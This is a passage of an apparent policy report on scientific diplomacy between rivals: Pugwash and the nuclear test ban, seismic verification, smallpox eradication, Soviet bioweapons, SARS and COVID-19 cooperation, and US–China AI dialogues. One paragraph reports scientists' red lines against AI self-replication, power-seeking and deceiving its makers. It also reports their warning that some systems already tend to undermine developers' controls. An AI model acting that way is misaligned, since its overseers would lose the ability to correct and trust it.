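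The clearest early trace of Pugwash in official papers concerns a ban on nuclear tests. Negotiators could not agree on how to check for underground explosions, which are hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted to send inspectors, and the Soviet Union called that spying. At a Pugwash conference in England in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that the host country could not tamper with. That December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept a few such stations on Soviet soil.

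In the same letter Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, because he believed the Americans had indicated this would be enough. He cited a remark by the American negotiator, Arthur Dean. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser and a Pugwash veteran, had also discussed low numbers with a Soviet scientist. But Washington still wanted eight to ten inspections, and Khrushchev felt the Americans had tricked him. As with the Scali lunch two months earlier, the listener had mistaken an informal remark for an offer.

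The two governments then gave up on banning underground tests. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory without the black boxes. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed historians' work and found a fairly strong case that Pugwash had influenced politics, particularly on this treaty. The influence was probably indirect, since the treaty left out the underground tests that the black boxes were meant to detect. Public alarm about radioactive fallout and fear after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 explain the treaty at least as well, though Pugwash scientists contributed to that alarm. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) describes how Joseph Rotblat, who organised the conferences, had worked since the early 1950s to alert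 the British public to fallout.

### The argument about missile defence

Pugwash more plausibly influenced the limits on missile defence. By the mid-1960s many American scientists thought missile defences would make war more likely, partly because the rival would build more missiles to get through them. They also thought defences would make striking first more tempting, because a defence that could not stop a full attack might stop the few missiles the rival had left after being struck. In the earlier example of a surprise attack, defences that cut the loss from striking first from 60 to 40 would lower the threshold for striking from 60% to 40%.

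*Unarmed Forces*, by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, makes the fullest case that Soviet scientists took this argument home. It disputes a common view that Western and Soviet activists had a negligible effect on Moscow's policy. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was sceptical when Americans made the case against missile defences in January 1964. Two Americans who knew him said he had become more sympathetic by the end of that year, after several smaller meetings. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits on missile defences and a Soviet military official spoke against them, and their disagreement attracted attention in Moscow. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each of them only two small defensive sites.

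The evidence is weakest on whether the scientists influenced the Soviet leadership, because few records survive of the advice that Soviet leaders received. In June 1967 Robert McNamara put the same argument to Alexei Kosygin at a summit in New Jersey, and Kosygin angrily rejected it. Three years of scientific contacts had not persuaded him. Leonid Brezhnev wanted an agreement with Nixon anyway. His engineers may well also have told him that Soviet missile defences would not work, in which case he gave up very little by limiting them. The scientists probably made the idea of such limits familiar and respectable in Moscow before the leaders had other reasons to want them.

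Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, was more generous. In a September 1972 report quoted by Evangelista (2023) in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, he credited the group's proposals with contributing to six treaties, including the test ban and the limits on missile defence. He was writing to justify continued government support, so he had a strong reason to exaggerate. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book about Pugwash, call its impact on world politics "modest", which seems about right for most of its history.

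### The Senate's case against Pugwash

In 1961 the staff of the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published a 139-page study of the Pugwash conferences, and the FAS newsletter reprinted its 15 conclusions. The staff said that supporters of communist causes had helped to found Pugwash and that Eaton sympathised with Moscow. They described the Soviet delegates as disciplined party members with far more political experience than the Americans, "who attended merely as individual scientists". They believed Moscow used the meetings to discredit American nuclear policy and to weaken American scientists' will to resist Soviet aggression. They also objected to the secrecy and to the presence of delegations from communist countries that Washington did not recognise.

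Historians using communist archives have confirmed much of what the staff said about control. As Evangelista and colleagues recount, the Soviet, Chinese and East European authorities chose their delegates and prepared them to follow the official line. China's Communist Party briefed its scientists before each meeting, debriefed them afterwards and cared more about their politics than their expertise. The historian Gordon Barrett thinks Beijing took part largely to hide its work on an atomic bomb. It tested the bomb in 1964, the year it stopped attending. John Krige, reviewing Barrett's work, objects that Barrett gives no evidence that the other scientists were fooled. In the early years the Soviet government hoped to use Pugwash for propaganda.

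The Senate staff were wrong, though, to think the Americans were naive. Wiesner and Walt Rostow both attended the Pugwash conference in Moscow in late 1960 and joined Kennedy's White House a few weeks later. Some American delegates kept in close touch with the White House, partly because it made the Soviets take them more seriously. In the early 1960s the State Department also forbade scientists who advised the government on arms control from pursuing separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

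Moscow controlled the Soviet delegates but not the meetings. The Americans did most of the persuading on missile defence. In 1969 the Czechoslovak group, whose travel and topics the Soviet authorities supervised, begged the organisers not to discuss the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. The organisers refused, and the group's participation ended bitterly.

Soviet control may have helped American ideas reach the leadership. One of the Soviet participants was a KGB officer, and Evangelista suggests that he could report on the discussions directly to the top. An independent Soviet scientist would have been more candid, but in the 1960s he would have struggled to get anyone in the Kremlin to listen. The Senate staff were right that a Soviet delegate's public statements were poor evidence of what he believed, but they seem not to have considered that he might also be carrying American arguments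 back to his government.

### American sensors near a Soviet test site

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, did more than talk. By 1985 the argument over nuclear tests was mostly about cheating. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Senate had not ratified it, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same, but Reagan declined.

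On 28 May 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to put three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The Soviet leadership formally backed the agreement only six weeks later, on 9 July, when it instructed the foreign ministry to tell Washington that the Soviet government supported it (*On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA*, 1986). American seismologists set up the first instruments in Kazakhstan that week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

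There were no Soviet nuclear explosions to record during the Soviet moratorium, and when Moscow resumed testing in February 1987, the Americans reportedly had to switch off their instruments during the tests. Instead, they studied how well the local rock carried seismic waves, and in September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions for this research. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) predicted that sensors in boreholes 300 feet deep would detect explosions at the test site equivalent to only a few tons of TNT.

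The rock mattered because seismologists estimate the size of a test with the formula *m* = *A* + *B* log *q*, where *m* is the magnitude of the seismic wave and *q* is the explosive yield in kilotons. They set *A* and *B* from past tests of known size. The American values came from Nevada and from a French site in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the wave. The rock under Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same bomb looks bigger there. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska that the Nevada formula put at 300 kilotons.

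Suppose, with invented numbers, that *B* is 0.75 and that the rock in Kazakhstan adds 0.3 to the magnitude. A legal test of 100 kilotons then looks like one of about 250. If the analysts subtract only half of the extra magnitude, the test still looks like 158 kilotons, which would be a violation. From 1977, US government analysts similarly used a correction about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to make sure they did not underestimate Soviet tests.

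Stations inside the country also help to reduce random error. American analysts using one kind of wave, recorded outside the country, could measure a test's yield to within a factor of two, so 95% of their estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Closer stations can pick up other kinds of wave, and combining three independent estimates of equal quality narrows the range to between 100 and 225 kilotons.

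Reagan's officials told Congress that, because estimates of a test's yield were uncertain by a factor of two, the Soviets might be testing at 300 kilotons while appearing to obey the 150-kiloton limit. But a 300-kiloton test would have had less than one chance in 40 of appearing legal, and the same chance of appearing to exceed 600 kilotons.

The administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which a shock wave crushes a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb. Inspectors have to know about the explosion in advance, so the method is useless for catching secret tests under a complete ban. In 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch a demonstration. CORRTEX put the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while Soviet seismic stations thousands of miles away put it at 140. (Both results were within the expected error, and neither government complained.)

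### What the stations changed

The stations made it harder to argue that Moscow would never let foreigners monitor its test sites. On 8 August 1986, a month after the first instruments arrived, the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest American tests for a year. NRDC gives its project much of the credit, saying that moderate members took it as a sign that the Soviet attitude to verification had changed. The House dropped the measure in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland. In 1988 a group of American universities and the US Geological Survey began a larger seismic programme with the Soviet Academy, which planned for about 20 stations in the Soviet Union. The 1990 American report on Soviet compliance no longer called violations of the test limit "likely". The stations were only one reason for this, since in 1988 Moscow had also handed over data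 on past tests.

American policy on testing changed much less. The Senate approved the 1974 treaty in September 1990, with new verification rules, but the United States kept testing until Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that verification had never been the main obstacle, because the administrations of the time wanted to continue testing. Paine worked for NRDC, which is a reason for caution. But a former Pentagon official, Frank Gaffney, wrote in 1988 that colleagues who hoped to slow down a test ban saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues. That year, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also found that well-calibrated seismic stations would be about as accurate as CORRTEX.

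The project came much closer than the Sanders panel to a private foreign policy, since NRDC made an agreement with a Soviet state body to promote a ban the president opposed. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, criticised it publicly. The administration refused to let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada unless they also watched a CORRTEX demonstration, which they declined to do. NRDC consulted the State Department often and offered to hand the stations over to the government. These steps seem a reasonable way to limit the damage to the president's authority, though they would not have satisfied anyone who thought only the president should make such agreements.

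### The academies' quieter talks

The US National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, avoided this kind of publicity. In 1980 it suspended its joint seminars with the Soviet Academy to protest the internal exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov. That same year it created a committee on arms control, which began meeting a Soviet counterpart in 1981. This let it punish the Soviet Academy without giving up the talks it considered most urgent. The US Navy did much the same when it refused Soviet hospitality but attended the annual meeting on incidents at sea.

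The American members included former officials and weapons scientists, among them Wolfgang Panofsky. They briefed the government on what they heard. Yevgeny Velikhov, the Soviet physicist who backed the NRDC stations in Moscow, also took part. The meetings were confidential, so it is hard to connect them with particular decisions.

The committee began similar talks with Chinese scientists in 1988. Twenty years later the two groups published a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms in English and Chinese. It was a modest result for two decades of meetings, but it was needed. The usual Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, also suggests intimidation, so an American who called his country's weapons a deterrent could seem to be making a threat.

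### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University began the main unofficial dialogue on military AI in October 2019. Brookings's *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a transcript of a public discussion among participants, reports 11 rounds by January 2025 and another planned for Munich that February. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, led the American team. The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, paid for the meetings.

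Chris Meserole, who helped to start the dialogue, said that the two teams published nothing about it for the first few years. Early on, each side wrote memos about the ways in which AI systems fail. He thought these were especially useful, because a country that believes its rival doesn't understand the dangers may decide to cut corners on safety too. If each side can see that the other understands them, that excuse is weaker. (It may still cut corners for other reasons.)

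The teams also played out imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, wrote the scenarios so that either country could have caused the accident. Some games put Americans and Chinese on the same team. She learned what each side feared most by comparing the scenarios they proposed.

In August 2024 the two institutions published a glossary of AI terms. They took encouragement from the five official nuclear powers, which had taken ten years to agree on a glossary of nuclear terms. One difficulty in translating AI terms is that Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so a proposal to cooperate on AI safety can sound like a proposal to cooperate on national security.

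Three months after the glossary came out, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had already agreed on this aim, and Kahl said they were proud that the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, who founded Minderoo, went further and said the glossary had led to the presidents' agreement.

The timing is consistent with the dialogue having had an influence, but there is almost no other evidence that it did. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, so Washington did not need persuading. The dialogue may have helped to persuade Beijing, or at least shown Chinese officials that the idea was safe to discuss, but no Chinese official seems to have said so publicly. Forrest had also paid for the project he praised.

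### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, deals with the danger that people will lose control of AI. It is more like the early Pugwash meetings. Its participants are mostly computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton from Canada, Stuart Russell from the United States and Andrew Yao from China, along with some policy specialists. They first met in England in October 2023 and called on AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

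At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. A system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. It should not be able to deceive its makers about whether it could do these things. In Venice that September, they discussed how countries could prepare for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants warned that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' controls.

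None of the red lines concerns the decision to launch nuclear weapons, so there is little reason to credit this series with the presidents' statement of November 2024. The series has shown that prominent Chinese scientists will sign warnings about losing control of AI. Some of them have access to the leadership; Xi, for example, wrote personally to Yao in June 2024. But a signed warning requires nothing of a government, and agreeing that a system should not deceive its makers is much easier than agreeing on a test for deception.

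### Can the Chinese participants speak freely?

Critics say that Chinese experts at such meetings can say only what the party allows, and the history of Pugwash supports this criticism. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, chaired the Tsinghua centre when the dialogue began. It is more useful to ask which subjects the restrictions affect.

Participants in the Brookings Institution discussion disagreed openly about whether AI would soon match human abilities in general. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist from Shanghai, said he was not speaking for China and that he did not believe current methods would achieve this. His colleague Dong Ting said many Chinese experts expected a breakthrough within about five years. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, described the debate inside China as fierce. The party seems to have had no fixed line on this technical question, or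 at least none that these speakers felt bound to follow.

They said much less about the Chinese military. When a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI differed, nobody answered at first, and then Schneider pointed out that the United States had published its policies and that the dialogue's participants were still waiting for comparable documents from China. Asked about an arms race, Lu said that China was worried about one and was restraining itself. An American official would be foolish to rely on Lu's statement, because Beijing would want foreigners to believe it whether or not it was true.

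## What happened when rivals cooperated against disease and banned biological weapons?

A government can lie more easily about whether it is holding back from an arms race than about whether a disease has disappeared. The Soviet Union supplied most of the vaccine for the campaign that ended smallpox, and the United States supplied much of the outside money. In the same years, Moscow secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program in violation of the treaty banning such weapons. American and Chinese cooperation against disease worked fairly well for some years after 2003, but much of it had collapsed by early 2026.

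### The campaign against smallpox

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, went to Minneapolis for the yearly assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO), which Moscow had boycotted for a decade. Manela recounts in *A Pox on Your Narrative* that Zhdanov opened by quoting Thomas Jefferson, then proposed that the world eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union had stopped the disease from spreading at home by 1936, but travellers kept bringing it back from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan. Zhdanov argued that no country could safely stop vaccinating until all of them were free of smallpox. He offered 25 million doses of a freeze-dried vaccine that could survive hot climates.

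The American delegation was unenthusiastic. Washington was funding a WHO campaign against malaria, which Moscow saw as a bid for influence in poor countries, and the smallpox plan looked like the Soviet response. The assembly adopted Zhdanov's goal but provided little money. For several years, only a medical officer and a secretary worked full-time on eradication in Geneva, according to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*.

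By 1965 the malaria campaign was failing, the Vietnam War was hurting America's reputation, and President Lyndon Johnson wanted something to announce for the United Nations' International Cooperation Year. That May he promised to help end smallpox within a decade. The smallpox programme relied on Soviet vaccine, and Johnson presented such work abroad as a way past the Cold War. At home, his administration defended the programme partly as a way to beat the Soviet Union, with one official justifying American health aid by saying that disease and poverty were the best breeding place for communism.

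The WHO began an intensified campaign against smallpox in January 1967. By Manela's figures, the Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses used. *40 Years without Smallpox*, a Russian account by Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov (2017), puts the Soviet share at over 1.5 billion. The United States gave about 190 million doses, mostly to western and central Africa, and $25 million in cash, on top of its large share of the WHO's budget. Donald Henderson, an American, ran the programme from Geneva, although the Soviets had at first objected that a Soviet idea should have a Soviet director. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the advanced analysis of samples. Henderson settled problems with the quality of Soviet vaccine privately to avoid embarrassing his suppliers.

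The countries that had smallpox spent about $200 million fighting it, twice what foreign donors gave, and supplied most of the more than 150,000 health workers. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) argues that many histories give Americans too much of the credit and skip the years before 1967, when India and Pakistan had already run pilot projects and started national campaigns. The paper is right about this groundwork, but there were still at least 10 million cases in 1966, so the extra money and staff that followed probably mattered a great deal. So did the switch from trying to vaccinate nearly everybody to finding each outbreak quickly and vaccinating the people around it. In parts of South Asia, vaccinators sometimes used force on people who refused.

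A hospital cook in Somalia caught the last natural case of smallpox in October 1977. Health workers searched for further cases for two more years, and in May 1980, less than five months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the WHO's assembly declared the disease eradicated.

Manela thinks the collaboration survived partly because the leaders on both sides approved it and then gave it little attention, leaving the work to specialists who agreed on what good medicine was. The WHO could also take the credit that neither superpower would have given the other. The United States had a financial reason too, since it spent $92.8 million on smallpox vaccination in 1968 alone. Once it could stop vaccinating, it would recover its $25 million in a little over three months.

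### Sabin's vaccine in the Soviet Union

Cooperation on polio began earlier and depended much more on a few people. In 1956 three Soviet virologists, including Mikhail Chumakov, toured American laboratories and met Albert Sabin in Cincinnati. Sabin was developing a vaccine from weakened live virus, but he could hardly test it in the United States because millions of children there had already received Jonas Salk's killed-virus vaccine. The Soviet Union had a growing polio problem and a health service that could vaccinate whole regions at once.

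*Sabin Saves the Day* (Vargha, 2018) notes that the FBI and the State Department approved the exchange even though the Pentagon warned that the materials and research could be used to make biological weapons. The first Soviet trial, in 1957, involved 67 children. Sabin later sent Chumakov enough vaccine for 300,000 people, and Chumakov's institute began making its own. By the end of 1959, more than 15 million people had received the vaccine. That December, the Soviet health minister ordered the vaccination of everyone between two months and 20 years old, some 77 million people.

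Many American doctors doubted Soviet figures, so an outside check was important. Dorothy Horstmann, a Yale virologist representing the WHO, confirmed that the trials were safe and that the vaccine prevented polio, according to Hotez (2017) in *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy*. The trials mostly lacked a comparison group of unvaccinated children, which made it harder to measure how well the vaccine worked, but cases fell sharply. The United States licensed Sabin's vaccine in stages between 1961 and 1963.

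The Pentagon's warning was reasonable, since the Soviet Union did later recruit civilian microbiologists to make weapons. There seems to be no evidence that the polio exchange helped them. In return for the risk, the United States got an American vaccine tested on a larger scale than it could have managed itself.

### A ban that nobody could check

President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, banned its members from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons. It provided no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

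Moscow was one of the treaty's three official guardians, along with Washington and London. In 1973, after signing the treaty but before it took effect, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that worked on weapons under the cover of civilian medical research. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy director, later estimated that more than 60,000 people worked in the Soviet programme as a whole. He had some reason to overstate the importance of his old job, but historians have also put the number in the tens of thousands.

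Zhdanov, who had proposed eradicating smallpox, also chaired a council of scientists that guided the Soviet biological weapons programme, according to the memoirs of Igor Domaradsky, his deputy on the council. Zhdanov's campaign against smallpox saved millions of lives, but it was not evidence of what else his government was doing.

The programme nearly came to light in April and May 1979, when anthrax killed at least 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. After reports of an accident reached the Western press, American analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. The National Security Archive says they found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound in the city, and learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited. When Washington asked Moscow for an explanation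 in March 1980, Soviet officials again blamed contaminated meat.

Scientific contacts then helped spread the lie. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had argued for Nixon's decision in 1969, wanted to investigate the outbreak. *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) describes how he asked the head of the Pugwash conferences to renew a request to Soviet officials on his behalf. In April 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States and gave their version at public meetings. An intelligence memorandum, *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (Einsel, 1988), covers one of these meetings. Meselson thought the account plausible, and his reputation made it easier for others to believe.

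He also did much to disprove it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city to interview survivors and families. Local pathologists had saved autopsy samples, and the researchers had what The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* calls "unique access" to Russian public health records. Their study, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, appeared in *Science* in 1994. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military compound, and animals had died further along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Deaths from bad meat would not have followed the wind, so the team concluded that anthrax had escaped from the compound.

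### Defectors and visits

Western governments learned how large the programme was from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) gives the fullest account of what followed. Kelly writes that London and Washington had gathered a good deal of intelligence by the mid-1980s, but only Pasechnik's evidence got their leaders' attention. George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with it, and he invited their experts to visit. David Kelly, a British weapons inspector, was the only person to take part in all the visits.

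In January 1991 British and American experts visited four institutes that Pasechnik knew well. Months of negotiation had given the Soviets time to clean up. The Soviet hosts closed some rooms, citing quarantine, and said that suspicious machinery was for grinding salt. At an institute in Siberia, technical staff admitted to research on the smallpox virus, but senior officials then contradicted them. Because the earlier campaign against smallpox had succeeded, most countries had by then stopped vaccinating, which left people more exposed to anyone who kept the virus for use as a weapon.

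The Soviets demanded return visits, and in December 1991 a team that included Alibek toured four American sites. They saw the decaying remains of the programme Nixon had ended, but claimed it was only mothballed. Alibek, who had heard for years that the Americans were secretly continuing the programme, later wrote that the trip convinced him they had stopped. He moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed that his side had deceived the visitors to Soviet sites.

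Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme and said he had ordered it to stop. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits. Russia would open any non-military biological site at any time, and a working group would arrange the rest. The American and British teams went to four sites in two trips, in October 1993 and January 1994, according to a minister's answer in the UK Parliament. At three of them they found signs of weapons work done after 1975.

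The teams disagreed with their hosts about what counted as a site. Two of the plants shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors wanted to see. The Russians insisted on a legal definition of a site, so the visitors could see these organisations only if they gave up one of their four visits. Russia never opened its military laboratories, and when the three governments exchanged confidential histories of their past programmes, Russia's fell well short of what the others expected.

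Russia's own visits to the West did lasting damage. In February 1994 Russian inspectors went to two American sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, which feared for its commercial secrets and agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to reveal anything valuable, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry. The three-way talks then gradually stopped, ending with a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996 that Washington did not answer.

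### What the talks are to blame for

Nixon had already decided to give up American biological weapons before the negotiations of the early 1970s, so the talks did not trick the United States into disarming. The treaty may have made cheating more attractive to the Soviet Union, which could now expect to be the only one of the two countries with such weapons. But Alibek's account suggests that many Soviet scientists believed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, the United States could not prove that it had kept its promise.

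The treaty failed to prevent the Soviet programme but made it illegal. Bush and Thatcher could therefore accuse Gorbachev of a specific violation, which Yeltsin later admitted. Kelly credits the visits with confirming what Pasechnik had said and encouraging Yeltsin's admission. Some facilities dismantled equipment or moved to civilian work, but several of them needed the business anyway, and Kelly is unsure how much the visits contributed.

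The best evidence for critics of dialogue is how Western leaders handled Moscow's biological weapons programme after 1990. They wanted Moscow's cooperation on many subjects, including the nuclear weapons scattered across the former Soviet Union, and were least likely to get it on biological weapons. Kelly says this made it hard to keep up the pressure. Governments that value a relationship have a reason not to press the issue most likely to damage it. The US State Department has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Moscow denies.

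Inspections might have helped, but probably less than they do with missiles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 40 suitable laboratories, ten of them do forbidden work, and inspectors may visit four. If inspectors choose at random, they have a 70% chance of visiting at least one of the ten. If the hosts have a cover story and inspectors recognise forbidden work only half the time they see it, the chance of catching the country falls to 42%. A defector who can name the right laboratories raises it to 94%, even with the cover story. If all ten are on military bases that inspectors cannot enter, the chance is zero. This is roughly what happened in Russia, where the visits worked best at the sites Pasechnik knew, and the West learned nothing from them about the military sites.

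From 1995 to 2001 the treaty's members negotiated an agreement that would have added declarations and inspections. George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft in July 2001. That December, its delegates proposed ending the negotiators' mandate less than two hours before a review conference was due to close. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) reports that many other delegations saw this as deliberate sabotage. The official American reason for rejecting the draft was that inspections could not reliably detect weapons work, and according to Klotz (2019), Barack Obama's officials later took the same view.

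The Russian experience gives that argument some support, since a clean report from inspectors who miss more than half of all violations could do more harm than good. But Kelly also lists the drug companies' reaction to the 1994 visits among the causes of Washington's rejection. The lack of inspections also left American conduct open to doubt. In September 2001, two months after the rejection, the New York Times revealed secret American research on defences against biological weapons. Diplomats told Rissanen that the United States had left this research out of its yearly declarations. The research may well have been legal, but other countries had no way to be sure. The treaty still has no inspectors. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the United Nations that his government would lead an effort to enforce it, using AI for verification.

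### Why smallpox was easier

Smallpox threatened both superpowers, and neither had anything to gain by cheating on the campaign to eradicate it. If the Soviet Union had secretly vaccinated fewer people than it said, it would have kept catching the disease from its neighbours. Failure would also have been obvious, because the disease spreads and causes an unmistakable rash, and WHO searchers could visit villages to look for cases.

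With biological weapons, each government was guarding against the other. A state that cheated might gain a weapon its rival lacked, and it could hide the work inside institutes that also made vaccines. Outsiders learned little unless there was an accident or somebody defected. The Soviet scientists who worked on vaccines were no more trustworthy than those who worked on weapons, and Zhdanov worked on both.

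Reporting a new epidemic falls somewhere in between. Every country wants to know about one early, but if the country where it starts reports it, neighbours may close their borders, exports may fall and rivals may blame it. Local officials may also get into trouble with their superiors for reporting an outbreak. A government can therefore want to stop the disease but still want to keep it quiet for a few more weeks, much as Moscow did after Chernobyl.

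### The United States and China after SARS

SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003. In April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that hospitals in Beijing were hiding cases, and China's leaders dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor. The disease killed nearly 800 people worldwide.

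The embarrassment over SARS made Chinese leaders more willing to accept foreign help. China built an electronic system for reporting infections, and in 2005 the two countries' health ministries set up a joint programme on new infectious diseases. Specialists from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) worked in Beijing and helped train Chinese disease investigators. When a dangerous new bird flu, H7N9, infected people in eastern China in 2013, Chinese scientists published its genetic sequence on the day they publicly reported it, and American laboratories had a sample of the virus within two weeks. This response was much better than the one to SARS, and China's own reforms deserve at least as much credit as American advice.

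This cooperation did not last. By 2018, as the two governments fought over trade, China had for more than a year refused to send American laboratories newer samples of the same virus. The United States also cut the CDC's staff in China from about 47 to about 14 after Trump took office in January 2017, according to a Reuters report in The Business Standard, *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak*. These figures include Chinese employees, and PolitiFact found that one HIV programme accounted for 11 of the jobs. But the programme that trained disease investigators went from four Americans to none.

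The most interesting loss was Linda Quick, an American epidemiologist who had a desk inside China's disease control agency. She left in July 2019 after learning that her post would end that September, according to KFF's *CDC Epidemiologist Embedded With China's Disease Control Agency Left Post In July*. The U.S. CDC said losing the post did not hinder its ability to get information. That is hard to believe entirely, since that was largely why she was there. Still, officials in Wuhan were slow to tell even Beijing what was happening that December, so if she had stayed, she might have heard only a few days before Washington did.

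### The first weeks of COVID-19

The CDC said it learned on 31 December 2019 of a "cluster of 27 cases of pneumonia" in Wuhan, the Taipei Times (2020) reported. On 3 January its director, Robert Redfield, spoke by phone with his Chinese counterpart, George Gao. They knew each other, and the call happened sooner than most military calls Washington has requested. But by Redfield's account, Gao told him there was no evidence that the disease was spreading between people. Gao may have believed this. On the same day, China's health commission ordered laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission.

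American officials offered within days to send experts, but China did not let any in until mid-February, when two Americans joined a WHO mission. Chinese authorities publicly acknowledged on 20 January that the disease was spreading from person to person, three days before they sealed off Wuhan.

Scientists did better than their governments. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, had the virus's genetic sequence by 5 January. On 11 January he let an Australian colleague, Edward Holmes, publish it online without official approval, and the next day the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification". China's government then released sequences of its own. Within days, American researchers had used the sequence to design a vaccine, and they gave it to the first volunteer in March. (Another Chinese scientist had sent a nearly complete sequence to a database run by the US government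 on 28 December. The staff there asked her for technical details, received no answer and never published it.)

Personal contacts therefore passed on some information quickly, but they could not make up for a government that wanted to control what came out. It is unclear whether a larger American office would have changed that, though it might have given Washington better reason to doubt the early reassurances.

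Since then the two governments have argued mostly about where the virus came from. American health agencies had funded some research on bat viruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through an American non-profit, and many American politicians suspect that the pandemic began with an accident there. China denies it. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group said that it could not settle the question, partly because China had not handed over early genetic data and laboratory records the group had requested. Releasing such records could clear China or implicate it, and Beijing has evidently decided not to take the risk.

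Washington has responded by cutting off money. In 2023 it barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health, which pays for most American public medical research, stopped researchers in China from using its restricted databases. An executive order the following month ended federal support for research in China that could make viruses or bacteria more dangerous. If the pandemic did start in a laboratory, it is sensible not to pay for more such work where American officials cannot inspect it. But with the money the United States also loses some of its right to ask questions, since the terms of its grants were one of the few grounds it had for demanding the Wuhan institute's laboratory notebooks. (The institute did not produce them.)

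Some official cooperation survives. In December 2024 the United States and China renewed their general agreement on science for five years, limiting it to basic research. American and Chinese health officials can still telephone each other, as Redfield and Gao did. But on 22 January 2026 the United States left the WHO, through which Washington and Moscow ran the smallpox campaign. China remained a member and had promised the organisation an extra $500 million.

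## How did the United States and China come to hold talks on AI?

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in May 2024, in Geneva. The talks produced little beyond one statement about nuclear weapons that November, and they lapsed until Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived them in Beijing in May 2026. In September the two governments announced a regular dialogue and an **AI incident channel**, a link for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The trade negotiators who did most of the work moved quickly but left the practical questions for later. By early December, neither government seemed to have said publicly who would run the channel or what would make anyone use it.

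### Geneva and Lima

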